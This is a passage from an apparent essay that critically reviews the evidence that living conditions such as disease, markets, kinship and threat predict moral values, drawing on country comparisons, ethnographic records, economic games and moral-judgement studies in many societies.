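In their reply to a commentary by Akaliyski that makes a similar argument, Claessens and colleagues welcome the discussion of different causal models but say that the commentary misinterprets their argument in places and overstates the potential problems. They repeat that most studies attempt no correction and that the usual corrections do little. A further response concedes part of the point in its title, *Controls for non-independence should reflect the data-generating process*. In simulations, the model using distances did best when the resemblance came from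 proximity, and the model using language did best when the resemblance came from the language tree.

That makes the success of these models in simulations less reassuring than it looks, because Claessens and colleagues knew how they had produced the resemblance between countries, and nobody knows this for real countries. Their criticism of existing research doesn't depend on having a perfect remedy, however, because controlling for latitude failed in plausible circumstances.

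The dispute is mostly about causes. For prediction, it matters more what someone already knows about a country. If they know only its living conditions, the uncorrected R² is the relevant figure, though they should expect less accurate predictions in parts of the world the original data didn't cover. For someone who can also use the moral values of the country's neighbours and linguistic relatives, the relevant figure is how much additional variation living conditions explain.

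### Nine conditions and 66 outcomes

Wormley and colleagues made the broadest estimate of what ecological conditions add, using nine of them to predict 66 cultural variables. On average, current levels of the nine conditions explained 16 percent of the variation between countries, and their averages over time explained 20 percent. Both figures exclude variation that the researchers attribute to spatial and cultural autocorrelation, the resemblance between countries that are close together or culturally related, so they already allow for some of the problem that affects the older correlations.

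How completely a comparison allows for shared history and proximity depends on the method. In describing their dataset, Wormley and colleagues mention analysing countries within world regions and using autocovariate models, which include the scores of nearby countries as an extra predictor. Claessens and colleagues' simulations give little reason to trust corrections based on broad regions. A correction that is too weak would leave some shared history in the 20 percent, while one that is too strong would remove some real effects of climate and disease.

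Averages predict better than current levels do, which fits the idea that values lag behind conditions. But the averages go back no further than 1950, and those for disease only to 1990, so they can't capture the conditions that people's distant ancestors faced. Averaging also smooths out unusual years, so a country's average unemployment over several decades describes its normal state better than one year's figure, and would be a better predictor even if values adjusted quickly.

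The figures also depend on what counts as ecology and as culture. The nine ecological conditions include wealth, inequality and unemployment, and the cultural variables include well-being, corruption and gender inequality as well as values and personality. National wealth plausibly predicts corruption, which would raise the average without showing whether disease is related to loyalty.

An average over 66 outcomes is a poor guide to any one of them. The average would be 20 percent if the conditions explained 20 percent of the variance in every outcome, but also if they explained 60 percent in 22 outcomes and none in the other 44. Moral outcomes alone can differ this much. In Atari and colleagues' comparison of countries, disease predicted the three binding concerns much better than care or fairness. On average, it explained 14 percent of the remaining variance in the five concerns, but that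 figure describes none of them well except perhaps loyalty.

A further difficulty is the number of predictors. Even random numbers seem to explain some of the variation, as noted earlier, and the amount is easy to work out. The scores of n countries can differ from their average in only n − 1 independent ways, because the differences have to add up to zero. A column of random numbers matches one of these ways, chosen at random, and so captures 1 ÷ (n − 1) of the variance on average. For k useless predictors,

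expected raw R² = k ÷ (n − 1)

With 60 countries, nine predictors unrelated to an outcome would still explain about 15 percent of its variance on average (9 ÷ 59). Averaging raw R² over 66 outcomes doesn't remove this inflation, because raw R² can't fall below zero, so no negative values offset the positive ones.

Adjusted R² removes this inflation:

adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²) × (n − 1) ÷ (n − k − 1)

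The table shows how much difference it makes with nine predictors. A negative figure means the predictors do worse than random numbers would be expected to.

| Countries | Expected raw R² from nine useless predictors | Adjusted value of a raw R² of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 47% | −52% |
| 43 | 21% | −2% |
| 60 | 15% | 6% |
| 96 | 9% | 12% |

These numbers of countries are realistic. The dataset includes any cultural variable with scores for at least 20 countries, and its comparison of Schwartz's values with ecology used 43 countries. Death rates from accidents and violence are available for only 96 countries, so a model with all nine conditions can't use more than 96 unless the researchers estimate the missing figures.

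If the 16 and 20 percent are adjusted values, this objection doesn't apply. If they are raw, much of the effect could be noise, although less than the table implies, because a model that first removes the variation due to proximity and ancestry leaves less for random predictors to fit. If it removes half, nine useless predictors would add about 8 percentage points instead of 15 in a sample of 60 countries. The difference between 16 and 20 percent is more reliable than either figure, because both come from nine predictors and overfitting should inflate them about equally.

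Adjustment estimates how much of the variation the best possible formula would explain. A formula fitted to limited data would explain less in new countries, because researchers have to estimate the weight of each condition. Suppose the nine conditions explain 20 percent of the variation in some value. If the conditions follow bell curves, a formula fitted to 60 countries would explain about 5 percent in countries outside the sample, and one fitted to 96 countries would explain about 12 percent.

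Wormley and colleagues have published their data and code, so others can run the more demanding test of fitting the formula without one region, such as South America or West Africa, and then predicting the values of the countries there. Holding out single countries would be too easy, because data from Peru would help predict Bolivia's values. It would also be useful to report the moral outcomes separately, and to leave out wealth, inequality and unemployment to see how much the more obviously natural conditions predict.

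The same caution applies to individual findings from the dataset. In The Conversation, Wormley's team mention testing more than 600 relationships and report a new finding that countries where the level of infectious disease varies more over time, such as India, have stricter social rules. This fits the theory of threat and tightness. But at the usual significance threshold, 600 tests of unrelated variables would produce about 30 significant results by chance, and more because countries aren't independent of one another. The link therefore needs to be confirmed with other data.

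### From countries to individuals

Even if the 20 percent is accepted as it stands, it is a share of the differences between countries. The four moral measures in Elbæk and colleagues' survey had between-country shares of about 4 to 12 percent. The share of individual differences that national conditions explain is the product of the two:

- for the moral circle, 20 percent of 4.4 percent, or 0.9 percent;
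- for moral identity, 20 percent of 12.3 percent, or 2.5 percent.

So the nine conditions would account for about 1 to 2.5 percent of the moral differences among individuals. This is only an illustration, because the two numbers come from different measures. The 20 percent figure is an average over personality, norms and much else, and nobody has shown that it holds for moral identity or the moral circle.

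The result would be higher for the parts of morality on which countries differ most. In Saucier and colleagues' student survey, country accounted for 24 percent of the variance in agreement that children need to learn respect for authority. If disease explains 28 percent of the variance between countries in such attitudes, as it did for the authority scores in Atari and colleagues' data, it would explain almost 7 percent of the variance among individuals. This estimate uses the most favourable figures available, and the 28 percent comes from an analysis that controlled for other features of culture but not for language ancestry.

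The same 20 percent is far more useful for guessing about countries than about people. With an R² of 20 percent, the conditions would correctly predict which of two countries has the higher average on some value about 65 times in 100, assuming that both the prediction and the value follow bell curves. For two people chosen at random from around the world, an R² of 1 to 2.5 percent would make the prediction right 53 to 55 times in 100, compared with 50 for a coin toss.

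## Ethnographic records of small-scale societies

Modern countries cover only a narrow range of the ways people have lived. Almost all of them have police, schools, markets and commercial farms, so comparing them can't show what people think of theft or cowardice where there is no state and everyone hunts or gathers their food. Anthropologists have lived in many societies that lacked some or all of these institutions and written detailed accounts of life there, called ethnographies.

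Other researchers turn these accounts into data by coding them. They read an ethnography's passages on a subject and give the society a score, such as 1 if a man may marry several wives and 0 if he may not, or a number from 1 to 4 for how strictly parents treat their children. The Human Relations Area Files (HRAF), an archive of thousands of ethnographies, makes this easier because anthropologists have indexed each paragraph by subject.

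### What the records add and what they distort

If living conditions matter, a wider range of them should raise R², the share of variance they explain. Suppose a condition explains 20 of every 100 units of variance in some value among modern countries, and its standard deviation is twice as large among small-scale societies. If its effect is the same, it explains four times as much variance there, or 80 units. If the variance due to everything else stays at 80 units, R² rises from 20 percent to 80 ÷ 160, or 50 percent. Some conditions have a very wide range. The 1,291 traditional societies in *Cultural transmission and ecological opportunity jointly shaped global patterns of reliance* (Vilela, Fristoe and colleagues, 2020) ranged from those that lived almost entirely by farming and herding to those that lived almost entirely by hunting, gathering and fishing.

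Reverse causes are also less of a worry, because few of these societies had clinics that could have reduced disease.

However, the scores depend on two outsiders, the ethnographer and the coder. In *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) quote two ethnographers of the Navajo who contradict each other. One reported that the Navajo must repay every debt and hate to accept a favour without giving something in return, while the other reported that they had no conception of a moral obligation to reciprocate. The Navajo score for reciprocity could therefore depend on which book the coder reads.

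Ethnographers also leave things out. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, looked for seven moral values in the records of 60 societies. The number they found in a society correlated at 0.43 with the number of paragraphs the archive held on it. The amount of writing about a society thus accounts for 18 percent of the variance in the number of values found. Wormley and colleagues' nine ecological conditions explain about the same share of cultural variation between countries.

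Coders can disagree even when they read the same paragraph. When an independent coder checked Curry and Mullins's coding, agreement was 0.75 for respect for property, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It was 0.14 for dividing disputed goods fairly, mostly because the independent coder counted any kind of sharing as fair division. The coders settled their differences by discussion, but another team might have settled them differently. Each society is also scored as if it had one view, so these records can't show how much its members disagreed.

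### Ancestry against surroundings

In *Cultural history, not ecological environment, is the main determinant of human behaviour*, Mathew and Perreault (2016) defend their 2015 analysis of whether the behaviour of 172 Native American tribes in western North America depended more on their surroundings or on their cultural history. The tribes lived in deserts, mountains and coastal forests and spoke languages from many families.

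They analysed 457 traits that each tribe either had or lacked. Each trait had 17 possible predictors, which described the local ecology, the tribe's place in the family tree of languages, and its distance from other tribes. They tested every combination of predictors, a total of 131,071 models per trait, and kept the one with the best score on the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards a close fit and penalises extra predictors. They then added up the sizes of the ecology coefficients and compared the total with that for language and distance, which together represented cultural history. Cultural history had the larger total for about 70 percent of the traits.

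This 70 percent is the share of traits for which one total exceeded the other, even slightly. It is not an R², and it would be the same whether the models predicted the traits well or badly.

It also has little to do with moral values. ASU News' *How we were raised, not physical environment, explains human behavior* lists the behaviours covered as subsistence, technology, economic organisation, settlement patterns, marriage and family, kinship systems, and ceremonies and rituals. None of these measures what people judge right or wrong. Rules about marriage and kinship come closest, but they count for no more in the total than whether a tribe makes baskets or adds salt to its food.

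Towner, Grote and Borgerhoff Mulder (2016), in *Problems modelling behavioural variation across Western North American Indian societies*, tried to reproduce Mathew and Perreault's analysis and concluded that it should be completely redone. Their main objection is that cultural history had more predictors. Even a useless predictor gets a coefficient that differs from zero by chance, and these errors accumulate instead of cancelling out when the coefficients' absolute values are added. By their count, 11 of the 17 predictors (65 percent) belonged to cultural history, so it is unsurprising that cultural history came out ahead for 70 percent of traits.

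Mathew and Perreault count 10 predictors for cultural history and 7 for ecology. They argue that this difference doesn't bias their results, because the AIC's penalty keeps most useless predictors out of the best model. They also got the same results after subtracting the size that a useless predictor's coefficient would have on average.

The penalty protects against useless predictors less well than they suggest. Under the AIC, a useless predictor enters the best model about 16 percent of the time, so if all 17 were useless, the model would contain two or three on average. If they were also unrelated to one another, cultural history would still have the larger total for roughly 70 percent of the traits with any predictor in their model by Towner and colleagues' count, or 62 percent by Mathew and Perreault's. The subtraction doesn't solve the problem either. It removes about 0.8 standard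 errors from each coefficient, the average size for a useless predictor. But only the useless predictors that look strong by chance get into the best model, and their coefficients average almost 1.9 standard errors.

Towner and colleagues also found that 24 of the 457 models never reached a stable solution, and that at least 29 traits had implausibly large coefficients. For adding salt to food, the totals were in the quadrillions. This can happen when a predictor perfectly separates the tribes that have a trait from those that lack it, because the fit then keeps improving as the coefficient grows. Mathew and Perreault answer this objection well. They removed the 29 traits and the results didn't change. This also removed half of the 24 unstable models, so very few could remain.

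The third objection concerns how Mathew and Perreault condensed their data on language and distance into a few predictors. They used principal component analysis, which is meant for a table with one row per tribe and one column per attribute. Towner and colleagues say Mathew and Perreault instead gave it a table of distances between pairs of tribes. This seems to be a misunderstanding of the language data, whose columns recorded which language groups each tribe belonged to. The criticism is stronger for geography, where Towner and colleagues plotted the spatial components and found that tribes far apart could have the same score on one of them. Such errors probably understate the importance of neighbours, so they don't explain why cultural history was the stronger predictor.

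Ancestry and neighbours probably still matter a great deal. Towner, Grote and two colleagues had themselves analysed 44 traits of the same 172 tribes in *Cultural Macroevolution on Neighbor Graphs* (2012), and found that a tribe's neighbours and linguistic relatives together best predicted most of the traits. But the 70 percent figure is too close to what chance would produce to show that cultural history outweighs ecology.

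The claim that the effects of ancestry may last for up to 15,000 years is even less secure. The Santa Fe Institute's *Social learning, not range of environments, best explains span of human behavior* (2015) bases it on the finding that tribes that speak Na-Dene languages behave more like each other than like speakers of Amerind languages. Mathew and Perreault had found larger effects for older branchings of the language tree. But they had eight predictors for the oldest level and only three for the most recent, and the effects shrank as the number of predictors fell. Most historical linguists also doubt that Amerind is a real language family.

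Ecology and ancestry are hard to separate even with better statistics. Nearby tribes share weather, soils and game, so an apparent effect of distance may be due to unmeasured features of the environment. Conversely, Mathew and Perreault argue that some of the apparent effect of ecology may be due to customs that people learned from others because those customs suited the place. Ancestry may also reflect past ecology. Vilela and colleagues estimated how many of the earliest domesticated plants and animals could live in each part of the world. This number still predicted how much a society relied on farming after the researchers accounted for its language family, its neighbours' reliance on farming, and the local variety of plants and mammals. They conclude that climate probably influenced where farming peoples moved and which species they took along. If so, a farming tradition inherited from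 one's ancestors also reflects the climates where those ancestors settled.

### Danger and strict norms

The evidence for the theory of threat and tightness first came from modern nations, which differ in so many ways that it is hard to know why some are stricter. Joshua Conrad Jackson, Michele Gelfand and Carol Ember (2020, described in Maryland Today) tested the theory on 86 nonindustrial societies that ethnographers recorded between the seventeenth and twentieth centuries. Societies with more disease, warfare, food scarcity and population pressure tended to be tighter.

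Jackson and colleagues rated each society's strictness in six areas: law and ethics, gender, child-rearing, marriage, sexuality, and funerals and mourning. *Ecological and cultural factors underlying the global distribution of prejudice* describes a similar procedure for 47 societies, in which trained assistants scored each area from 1 to 4. The scores had a reliability of 0.87, which for six areas implies an average correlation of about 0.53 between any two. Societies that were strict about funerals therefore tended to be strict about marriage too, as would be expected if tightness is a general feature of societies. But if one assistant scored all six areas, their overall impression of the society could produce the same pattern.

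The similar result is good evidence for the theory, because many explanations for the pattern among modern nations don't apply to these societies, which had no national income statistics, television or ministries of health. But the result doesn't show that threat explains much of the variation. In a sample of 86, a correlation as low as 0.21 would be statistically significant but explain less than 5 percent of the variance. The danger and strictness ratings also come from ethnographies, and an ethnographer who visited during a war may have seen unusually strict discipline.

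This kind of tightness is closer to morality than the measure for modern nations, which includes whether people may eat in a lift. A society must have strict rules about sex to score high on sexuality, and such rules are much of what questionnaires measure as purity. The score therefore mixes how strict a society is with what it is strict about. In the simulations of Roos and colleagues, danger affected only how strict a society was, so a link between threat and this score could partly reflect a link between threat and particular values.

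The study of 47 societies also measured prejudice against outsiders, combining hostility to other societies with acceptance of violence against them. Tighter societies scored higher, which suggests that they also tend to distinguish more sharply between people to whom moral rules apply and people to whom they don't.

### Seven widely praised behaviours

Everything so far concerns differences between societies, but Curry and colleagues asked what societies agree on. They start from the theory that morality is a set of solutions to problems of cooperation, and use game theory to distinguish seven such problems. For instance, relatives benefit from helping each other, and two people who want the same thing can avoid a fight if they let whoever had it first keep it. If the theory is right, people everywhere should approve of the behaviours that solve these problems.

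To test this, they collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms from the records of 60 societies, chosen to represent the world's regions and to include few closely related societies. Each society had at least 1,200 pages of material and had been studied by a professional ethnographer who stayed for more than a year and knew the language. The coders noted whenever a paragraph presented one of the behaviours as good or bad. They recorded 962 such judgements, and 961 were favourable.

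The exception came from Chuuk, an island society in Micronesia, where an ethnographer reported that people admired open theft because it showed the thief was not afraid. Seven other paragraphs about Chuuk described respect for property as good.

Alfano and colleagues extended the search to 256 societies and 9,653 paragraphs by having a computer count words associated with each behaviour, such as "clan" for family and "gallant" for bravery. They tested whether the percentage of such words differed by world region or by subsistence mode. The last two columns of the table give the share of the variation among paragraphs that region and subsistence mode each account for. These shares are calculated from ranks because most paragraphs contained no words associated with a given behaviour.

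| Behaviour | Societies with an approving passage (of 60) | Variation among paragraphs due to region | Variation among paragraphs due to subsistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping family | 78% | 1.4% | 2.2% |
| Helping one's group | 73% | 2.9% | 0.9% |
| Returning favours and injuries | 72% | 1.4% | 0.1% |
| Bravery (with generosity in the word counts) | 53% | 5.5% | 1.7% |
| Deferring to superiors | 58% | 1.7% | 1.1% |
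| Dividing disputed goods fairly | 15% | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| Respecting property | 90% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

The evidence for near-unanimous approval is stronger for some behaviours than for others. Coders found passages about property in 54 societies but about fair division in only nine. If 5 percent of the world's societies disapproved of respecting property, a random sample of 54 would include at least one of them about 94 percent of the time. But even if 28 percent disapproved of fair division, a random sample of nine would include none of them about 5 percent of the time.

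The coding rules also made approval easy to find. A mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" counted as approval, although an ethnographer might use either phrase without reporting anyone's opinion. The examples of respecting property included not stealing "from your group at least", so a society that honoured theft from its neighbours could still count as respecting property.

It is also unclear what would refute the theory. Curry and colleagues say people will condemn a cooperative behaviour only when it interferes with some larger form of cooperation, such as when thieves loyally help each other rob a bank. In a comment published with the study, the psychologist Paul Bloom asks whether anarchists who reject obedience to superiors would count against the theory. Curry and colleagues answer that they looked for such views and found none among their 60 societies, which suggests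 that such views are rare.

The percentages in the last two columns are shares of the variation among paragraphs, including paragraphs about the same society. Two such paragraphs can differ greatly because one is about inheritance and the other about war. Subsistence mode is a feature of a whole society, so it can't explain these differences. The small percentages therefore don't show that subsistence hardly matters, though Alfano and colleagues read them as evidence for universal morality. If only a tenth of the variation among paragraphs lay between societies, the 2.2 percent for family would amount to 22 percent of the variation between societies.

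The word counts are also a crude measure. Alfano and colleagues compared them with the earlier hand coding. The counts flagged 579 paragraphs as being about family values, but the human coders had marked only 110 of those. Agreement between the computer and the coders ranged from 0.08 to 0.25 on the same scale as before. The counts also can't distinguish praise from criticism. This much error would hide all but the strongest effects of subsistence, so we can't tell from the study whether those effects are large or small.

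### What agreement leaves for ecology to predict

Predictions about a society's morals can be very accurate even when R² is low. If every society approves of helping family, that approval doesn't vary, so there is nothing for ecological or economic conditions to explain. Someone who guessed that an unfamiliar society praises family loyalty would almost always be right, even without knowing its crops or diseases.

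Societies that share values can still rank them differently, and seven values can be ranked in 5,040 ways. Curry and colleagues could not measure rankings, but their impression was that some societies put family before group while others did the reverse, and that the duty of revenge was overwhelming in some places but overridden by group harmony in others. The large gap between countries in willingness to lie in court for a friend may also be a difference in ranking, since people in all those countries presumably value both friendship and honesty.

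Rankings can also vary within one tradition. In another published comment, the philosopher David Wong notes that Confucius thought a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, while the later Confucian Xunzi put righteousness before obedience to one's father.

Societies that share a value can also disagree about what it requires and whom it protects. In another comment on the study, Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban describe an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as the other. The one who worked more thought it fairer to divide the earnings in proportion to work, while the other preferred equal shares. Alfano and colleagues quote an account in which the Bedouin take pride in stealing an enemy's cattle. Among the Sarakatsani, herders in Greece, even the victims admired an animal thief who escaped detection. Both groups depended on animals that were easy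 to steal, so both cases fit the theory that herding makes toughness valuable. But the Pashtun, many of whom farm, also encouraged children to steal from other houses and saw success as a sign of self-reliance.

Much of morality falls outside the seven behaviours. Bloom points out that people everywhere care about sexual conduct and the treatment of the dead, and doubts that anyone outraged by bestiality is worried about cooperation. Smith and Kurzban add the example of the Indian prohibition on killing cows. Curry and colleagues expect to explain many sexual rules eventually as aids to cooperation, but agree that nobody understands them well yet. The list also leaves out purity, one of the concerns that disease predicted best in the comparison of countries. This omission makes morality look more uniform and leaves less variation for ecological conditions to predict.

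Curry and colleagues' theory predicts that living conditions will affect rankings, because people should put most weight on the kinds of cooperation that benefit them most. Neither study tested this, but the averages in Alfano and colleagues' data offer some hints. Words for bravery and generosity made up 0.78 percent of the text about herders, more than for any other subsistence mode. But the figure was lowest, at 0.34 percent, for societies that combine herding with farming, which also have animals to defend.

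Family words were almost twice as common in texts about intensive farmers as in those about hunter-gatherers (1.26 versus 0.68 percent), which fits the idea that farming ties people to their relatives. But they were nearly as common in texts about commercial economies (1.13 percent), where theories of kinship and markets predict fewer. All these figures depend on what ethnographers chose to write about. Those who visited herders, for example, may well have written more about raids than inheritance because they found raids more interesting.

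## Economic games and moral-judgement tests in many societies

Field researchers can give people in many societies the same task and record their responses, instead of relying on what ethnographers chose to write about. Most of the resulting evidence on morality comes from games played for real money and short stories about wrongdoing.

### How the games work

Suppose the first player in an ultimatum game receives 100 coins and offers 30 to an anonymous partner. If the partner accepts, the first player keeps 70 and the partner gets 30. If the partner refuses, both get nothing. Someone who cared only about money would accept a single coin, so a selfish player who expected a selfish partner would offer one. In the dictator game, the partner can't refuse the offer.

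*"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005) reports that ultimatum offers among students average 40 to 45 percent, and that partners refuse offers of 20 percent about half the time. With 100 coins to divide, a proposer who offers 20 would therefore keep 80 half the time, or 40 on average, while one who offers 45 and is sure of acceptance keeps 55. A selfish student who understood this would make a generous-looking offer. Dictators, whose partners cannot refuse, usually give only 20 to 30 percent on average, and their most common gift is nothing.

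### Offers in 15 societies

*In Search of Homo Economicus* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2001) reported on ultimatum games in 15 small-scale societies, including foragers, slash-and-burn gardeners, nomadic herders and settled farmers. Players divided a sum worth a day or two's wages. Average offers ranged from 26 percent among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58 percent among the Lamelara, who hunt whales in Indonesia, compared with close to 44 percent in industrial societies. The table shows some of the groups.

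| Group | Average offer | Offers refused |
|---|---|---|
| Machiguenga (Peru) | 26% | 1 of 21 |
| Hadza, small camp (Tanzania) | 27% | 8 of 29 |
| Tsimané (Bolivia) | 37% | 0 of 70 |
| Gnau (Papua New Guinea) | 38% | 10 of 25 |
| Hadza, big camp (Tanzania) | 40% | 5 of 26 |
| Au (Papua New Guinea) | 43% | 8 of 30 |
| Orma (Kenya) | 44% | 2 of 56 |
| Aché (Paraguay) | 51% | 0 of 51 |

Prudence can't explain all of these offers. Nobody among the Tsimané or the Aché rejected an offer, and the Tsimané gave almost as much in the dictator game (32 percent) as in the ultimatum game. In nearly every group where the researchers could estimate the most profitable offer for the proposer, people offered more.

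Offers varied widely, within peoples as well as between them. The two Hadza camps share a language and a way of life, but their offers differed by 13 percentage points, about two fifths of the gap between the Machiguenga and the Lamelara. Among the Sangu of Tanzania, farmers and herders made almost the same offers, 41 and 42 percent, despite their different subsistence. Peoples living in the same country did not always make similar offers. The Torguud and Khazax of Mongolia offered 35 and 36 percent, but in Ecuador the Quichua offered 27 percent and the Achuar 42.

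### Markets and cooperation as predictors

Henrich and colleagues ranked the groups on market integration (how much people rely on market exchange in daily life) and payoff to cooperation (how much a group gains by producing things together), and tried to predict each group's average offer from the two rankings. The Machiguenga and Tsimané ranked lowest on payoff to cooperation because their families work almost entirely on their own. The Lamelara hunt whales in canoes with crews of a dozen or more, so they need an accepted way of dividing the catch.

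Groups that ranked higher on either measure made higher offers. The two rankings together explained 68 percent of the variance between groups, compared with the 16 to 20 percent that Wormley and colleagues' nine conditions explained across countries. An individual's sex, age and relative wealth did not significantly predict their offer, but their group's two rankings did.

The 68 percent figure is imprecise because it comes from only 15 cases. If the combined prediction is treated as a single correlation, the 95 percent confidence interval for R² runs from roughly 30 to 90 percent. Extreme cases also have a lot of influence in such a small sample, and the Lamelara have both the highest offers and an unusually cooperative way of making a living. Overfitting is a smaller concern, because adjusted R² with two predictors is still about 63 percent.

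The research team made the rankings by judgement. If the rankers already knew the offers, this could have affected where they placed doubtful cases. R² would also be too high if the team had considered several rankings and kept the two that best predicted the offers.

There is a further puzzle in the published numbers. The 2001 paper gives the normalised coefficient of each ranking as about 0.3. If this means that offers and rankings were both measured in standard deviations, then

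R² = 0.3² + 0.3² + 2 × 0.3 × 0.3 × r

where r is the correlation between the two rankings. Even if r were 1, R² would be only 36 percent, and if the rankings were unrelated it would be 18. Either "normalised" means something else here or one of the figures is wrong. The longer 2005 report describes the rankings as explaining a substantial portion of the variation between groups. That seems a safer conclusion than any exact percentage.

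Curtin and colleagues cite a second round of games, from 2010, as further evidence that people in more market-integrated societies tend to treat strangers more fairly. This supports the direction of the original finding but can't confirm the 68 percent, because that figure depended on both market integration and the payoff to cooperation.

Evidence for the market hypothesis also comes from outside the games. Otto, in *The cultural foundations of cooperation enforcement* (2026), cites 2023 work by the economist Benjamin Enke as showing that market integration fosters generalised morality, in which people have obligations to everyone, not only to their own group. Otto adds that markets seem to make people more patient, and that such traits tend to occur alongside institutions that reinforce them. A society with more trade is therefore likely to differ from its neighbours in many other ways,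 any of which could affect how people treat strangers. Comparing people in the same village who trade to different degrees is a better test of whether trading itself matters, because they share a history, a religion and local leaders.

### What the players thought they were playing

The rules were the same everywhere, but Henrich and colleagues suspect that players looked for a familiar situation that resembled the game and acted as they would in it. The Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea refused offers of more than half almost as often as low ones. In their societies, accepting a large gift puts a person in a subordinate position and creates a debt that the giver can call in at any time. Their refusals therefore can't all be counted as punishment for unfairness.

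The Hadza and the Aché both hunt and share meat, but they played the ultimatum game very differently. Many Hadza hunters look for ways to avoid sharing, and give meat away because they fear gossip and ostracism. In the game, Hadza proposers made low offers, and responders often refused them. Aché hunters leave their kill at the edge of camp, often claiming to have caught nothing, and others find it and divide it carefully. In the game, 94 percent of Aché proposers offered more than 40 percent of the money.

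These parallels are plausible, but the researchers drew them after seeing the results, and a detailed ethnography will contain a parallel for almost any result. The Orma provide better evidence because they made the comparison themselves. In a public goods game, players pay into a common pool that the experimenter enlarges and divides equally. The Orma soon called it a *harambee* game, after the Kenyan custom of village collections for schools and roads, and contributed 58 percent of their money. The Machiguenga, who rarely cooperate outside the family, contributed 22 percent.

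If players do interpret the games in this way, a low offer needn't mean weak morals. In an essay republished by the online magazine Evonomics (2016), Joseph Henrich argues that the games measure "market norms" for brief cash dealings, not generosity to family or loyalty to friends. Someone who keeps most of the money may be favouring relatives over a stranger, which many societies would regard as right. This makes the link with markets less surprising, since the games resemble market dealings. How much a society trades may help predict how its members will treat an anonymous partner, but it is a much weaker guide to how they will treat a cousin.

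### Intent in ten societies

Stories about wrongdoing measure moral judgement more directly. In the experiment by Barrett and colleagues, each participant heard four stories, in which someone hit a person, poisoned a village well, took another person's bag or broke a food taboo. Some versions specified whether the character acted on purpose or by accident. Others didn't mention intent but gave the character a reason for or against the act. Participants rated how bad the act was, how much punishment it deserved and how it would affect the wrongdoer's reputation.

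Across all ten societies, the odds of a judgement one step harsher on the five-point scale were about five times as high when there was intent or a motive. The effect was largest for theft, where the odds rose twentyfold, and smallest for the food taboo, where they rose by half. The importance of intent varied most between societies for theft and hardly at all for the food taboo. This is the reverse of what one might expect from Western research, which finds that intent matters less for purity than for harm.

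In the statistical model of the judgements, the variance is 1.05 for differences between societies in overall harshness, 0.81 for differences between individuals, and only 0.26 for differences between societies in the effect of intent. Such a model also assumes random variation in each answer, about 3.3 on the same scale. With that included, differences in societies' overall harshness account for roughly 15 percent of the total variance, and differences in how they treat intent account for about 4 percent. The 15 percent is a little above the between-country shares in Elbæk and colleagues' survey, as might be expected in a sample chosen for its diversity.

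People agreed more about excuses. Participants in every society judged a blow less harshly if it was struck in self-defence, or to reach a bucket and put out a fire. No society excused a man who hit a weak person in the sincere belief that this would toughen the victim up.

In a 2016 Cognition and Culture blog post, *How not to combine ethnography and experiments*, the anthropologist Dan Sperber doubted that the answers were comparable. He pointed out that people on Yasawa judged almost every act in the main set of stories equally mildly, perhaps because they thought the proper way to answer was to point to the middle of the scale. The theft in the story was also between strangers, while nearly all Yasawans know one another and are more tolerant of theft from outsiders, such as the owners of tourist resorts. Clark Barrett replied that differences in interpretation might indeed account for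 some or even all of the variation.

Two findings suggest that measurement problems don't account for all of the low weight Yasawans gave to intent. Yasawans did excuse self-defence and necessity, so they weren't giving the same answer to everything. Curtin and colleagues also describe later research in which indigenous Fijians gave more weight to intent after a task that made them think about people's thoughts. Many Pacific societies discourage speculation about other people's minds. If that habit makes intent less noticeable, a reminder should have this effect, which a misunderstanding of the rating scale would not explain.

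### Kinship and intent

Curtin and colleagues used the same ten societies to test the idea that people pay less attention to intent where kinship is intensive. One of their reasons for expecting this is that ignoring intent removes a source of conflict between clans. If a man from one clan kills a man from another, the clans may agree about what happened, but each will believe its own account of why, and nobody is neutral enough to settle the question.

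To test the theory, the researchers asked an ethnographer from each of the ten sites to describe nine local customs, including cousin marriage, clans and where couples live after marrying. Three coders scored each custom from 0 to 1 for kinship intensity. Neither the ethnographers nor the coders knew the hypothesis. The researchers registered their prediction before the final analysis, but after some preliminary work on the data.

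For each one-standard-deviation increase in kinship intensity, the gap between how harshly people judged intended and unintended wrongs shrank by 0.30 standard deviations. The gap shrank most for theft (0.53), less for hitting (0.30) and poisoning (0.22), and not detectably for the food taboo. It shrank because people judged unintended wrongs more harshly where kinship was more intensive, while their judgements of intended wrongs were about equally harsh whatever their kinship system.

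Curtin and colleagues say that kinship explains a substantial portion of the variation between societies, but they don't give an R². The gaps they report for the four societies at the extremes give some idea of how well kinship predicts that variation. The last column shows their average result applied to each society's kinship score.

| Society | Kinship intensity (0–1) | Observed gap | Predicted gap (approximate) |
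|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 0.01 | 1.35 | 1.1 |
| Storozhnitsa (Ukraine) | 0.09 | 1.80 | 1.0 |
| Sursurunga (Papua New Guinea) | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.4 |
| Yasawa (Fiji) | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.2 |

The formula predicts the overall direction correctly, but its errors are large. The Sursurunga distinguish accidents from intended wrongs about twice as sharply as it predicts. The Himba have a lower kinship score (0.55), so they should distinguish the two more sharply than the Sursurunga do, yet intent had no significant overall effect on their judgements.

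The result is also less certain than its narrow confidence interval (0.22 to 0.39) suggests. The statistical model lets overall harshness vary between societies, but it assumes that the effect of intent varies only with kinship. It therefore treats 321 people as separate evidence about kinship, although there are only ten kinship scores. With ten cases, a correlation must reach 0.63 (an R² of 40 percent) to be statistically significant. Even an R² of 64 percent would have a confidence interval of about 12 to 90 percent.

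Yasawa matters a great deal here because it has the highest kinship score, shows almost no effect of intent, and supplied a fifth of the participants. It also has the custom of not speculating about other minds, which could explain its result without kinship. The pattern hardly changed without Los Angeles, the only city, but leaving out Yasawa would be a harder test.

Curtin and colleagues also checked whether natural danger could explain the differences. They measured the risk of floods, droughts, earthquakes and cyclones within 50 kilometres of each site, as well as the yearly range of temperature. Neither measure significantly changed the effect of intent, and the link with kinship remained when they controlled for either one. Kinship customs were the better predictor in this study, though ten sites are too few to rule out an effect of danger.

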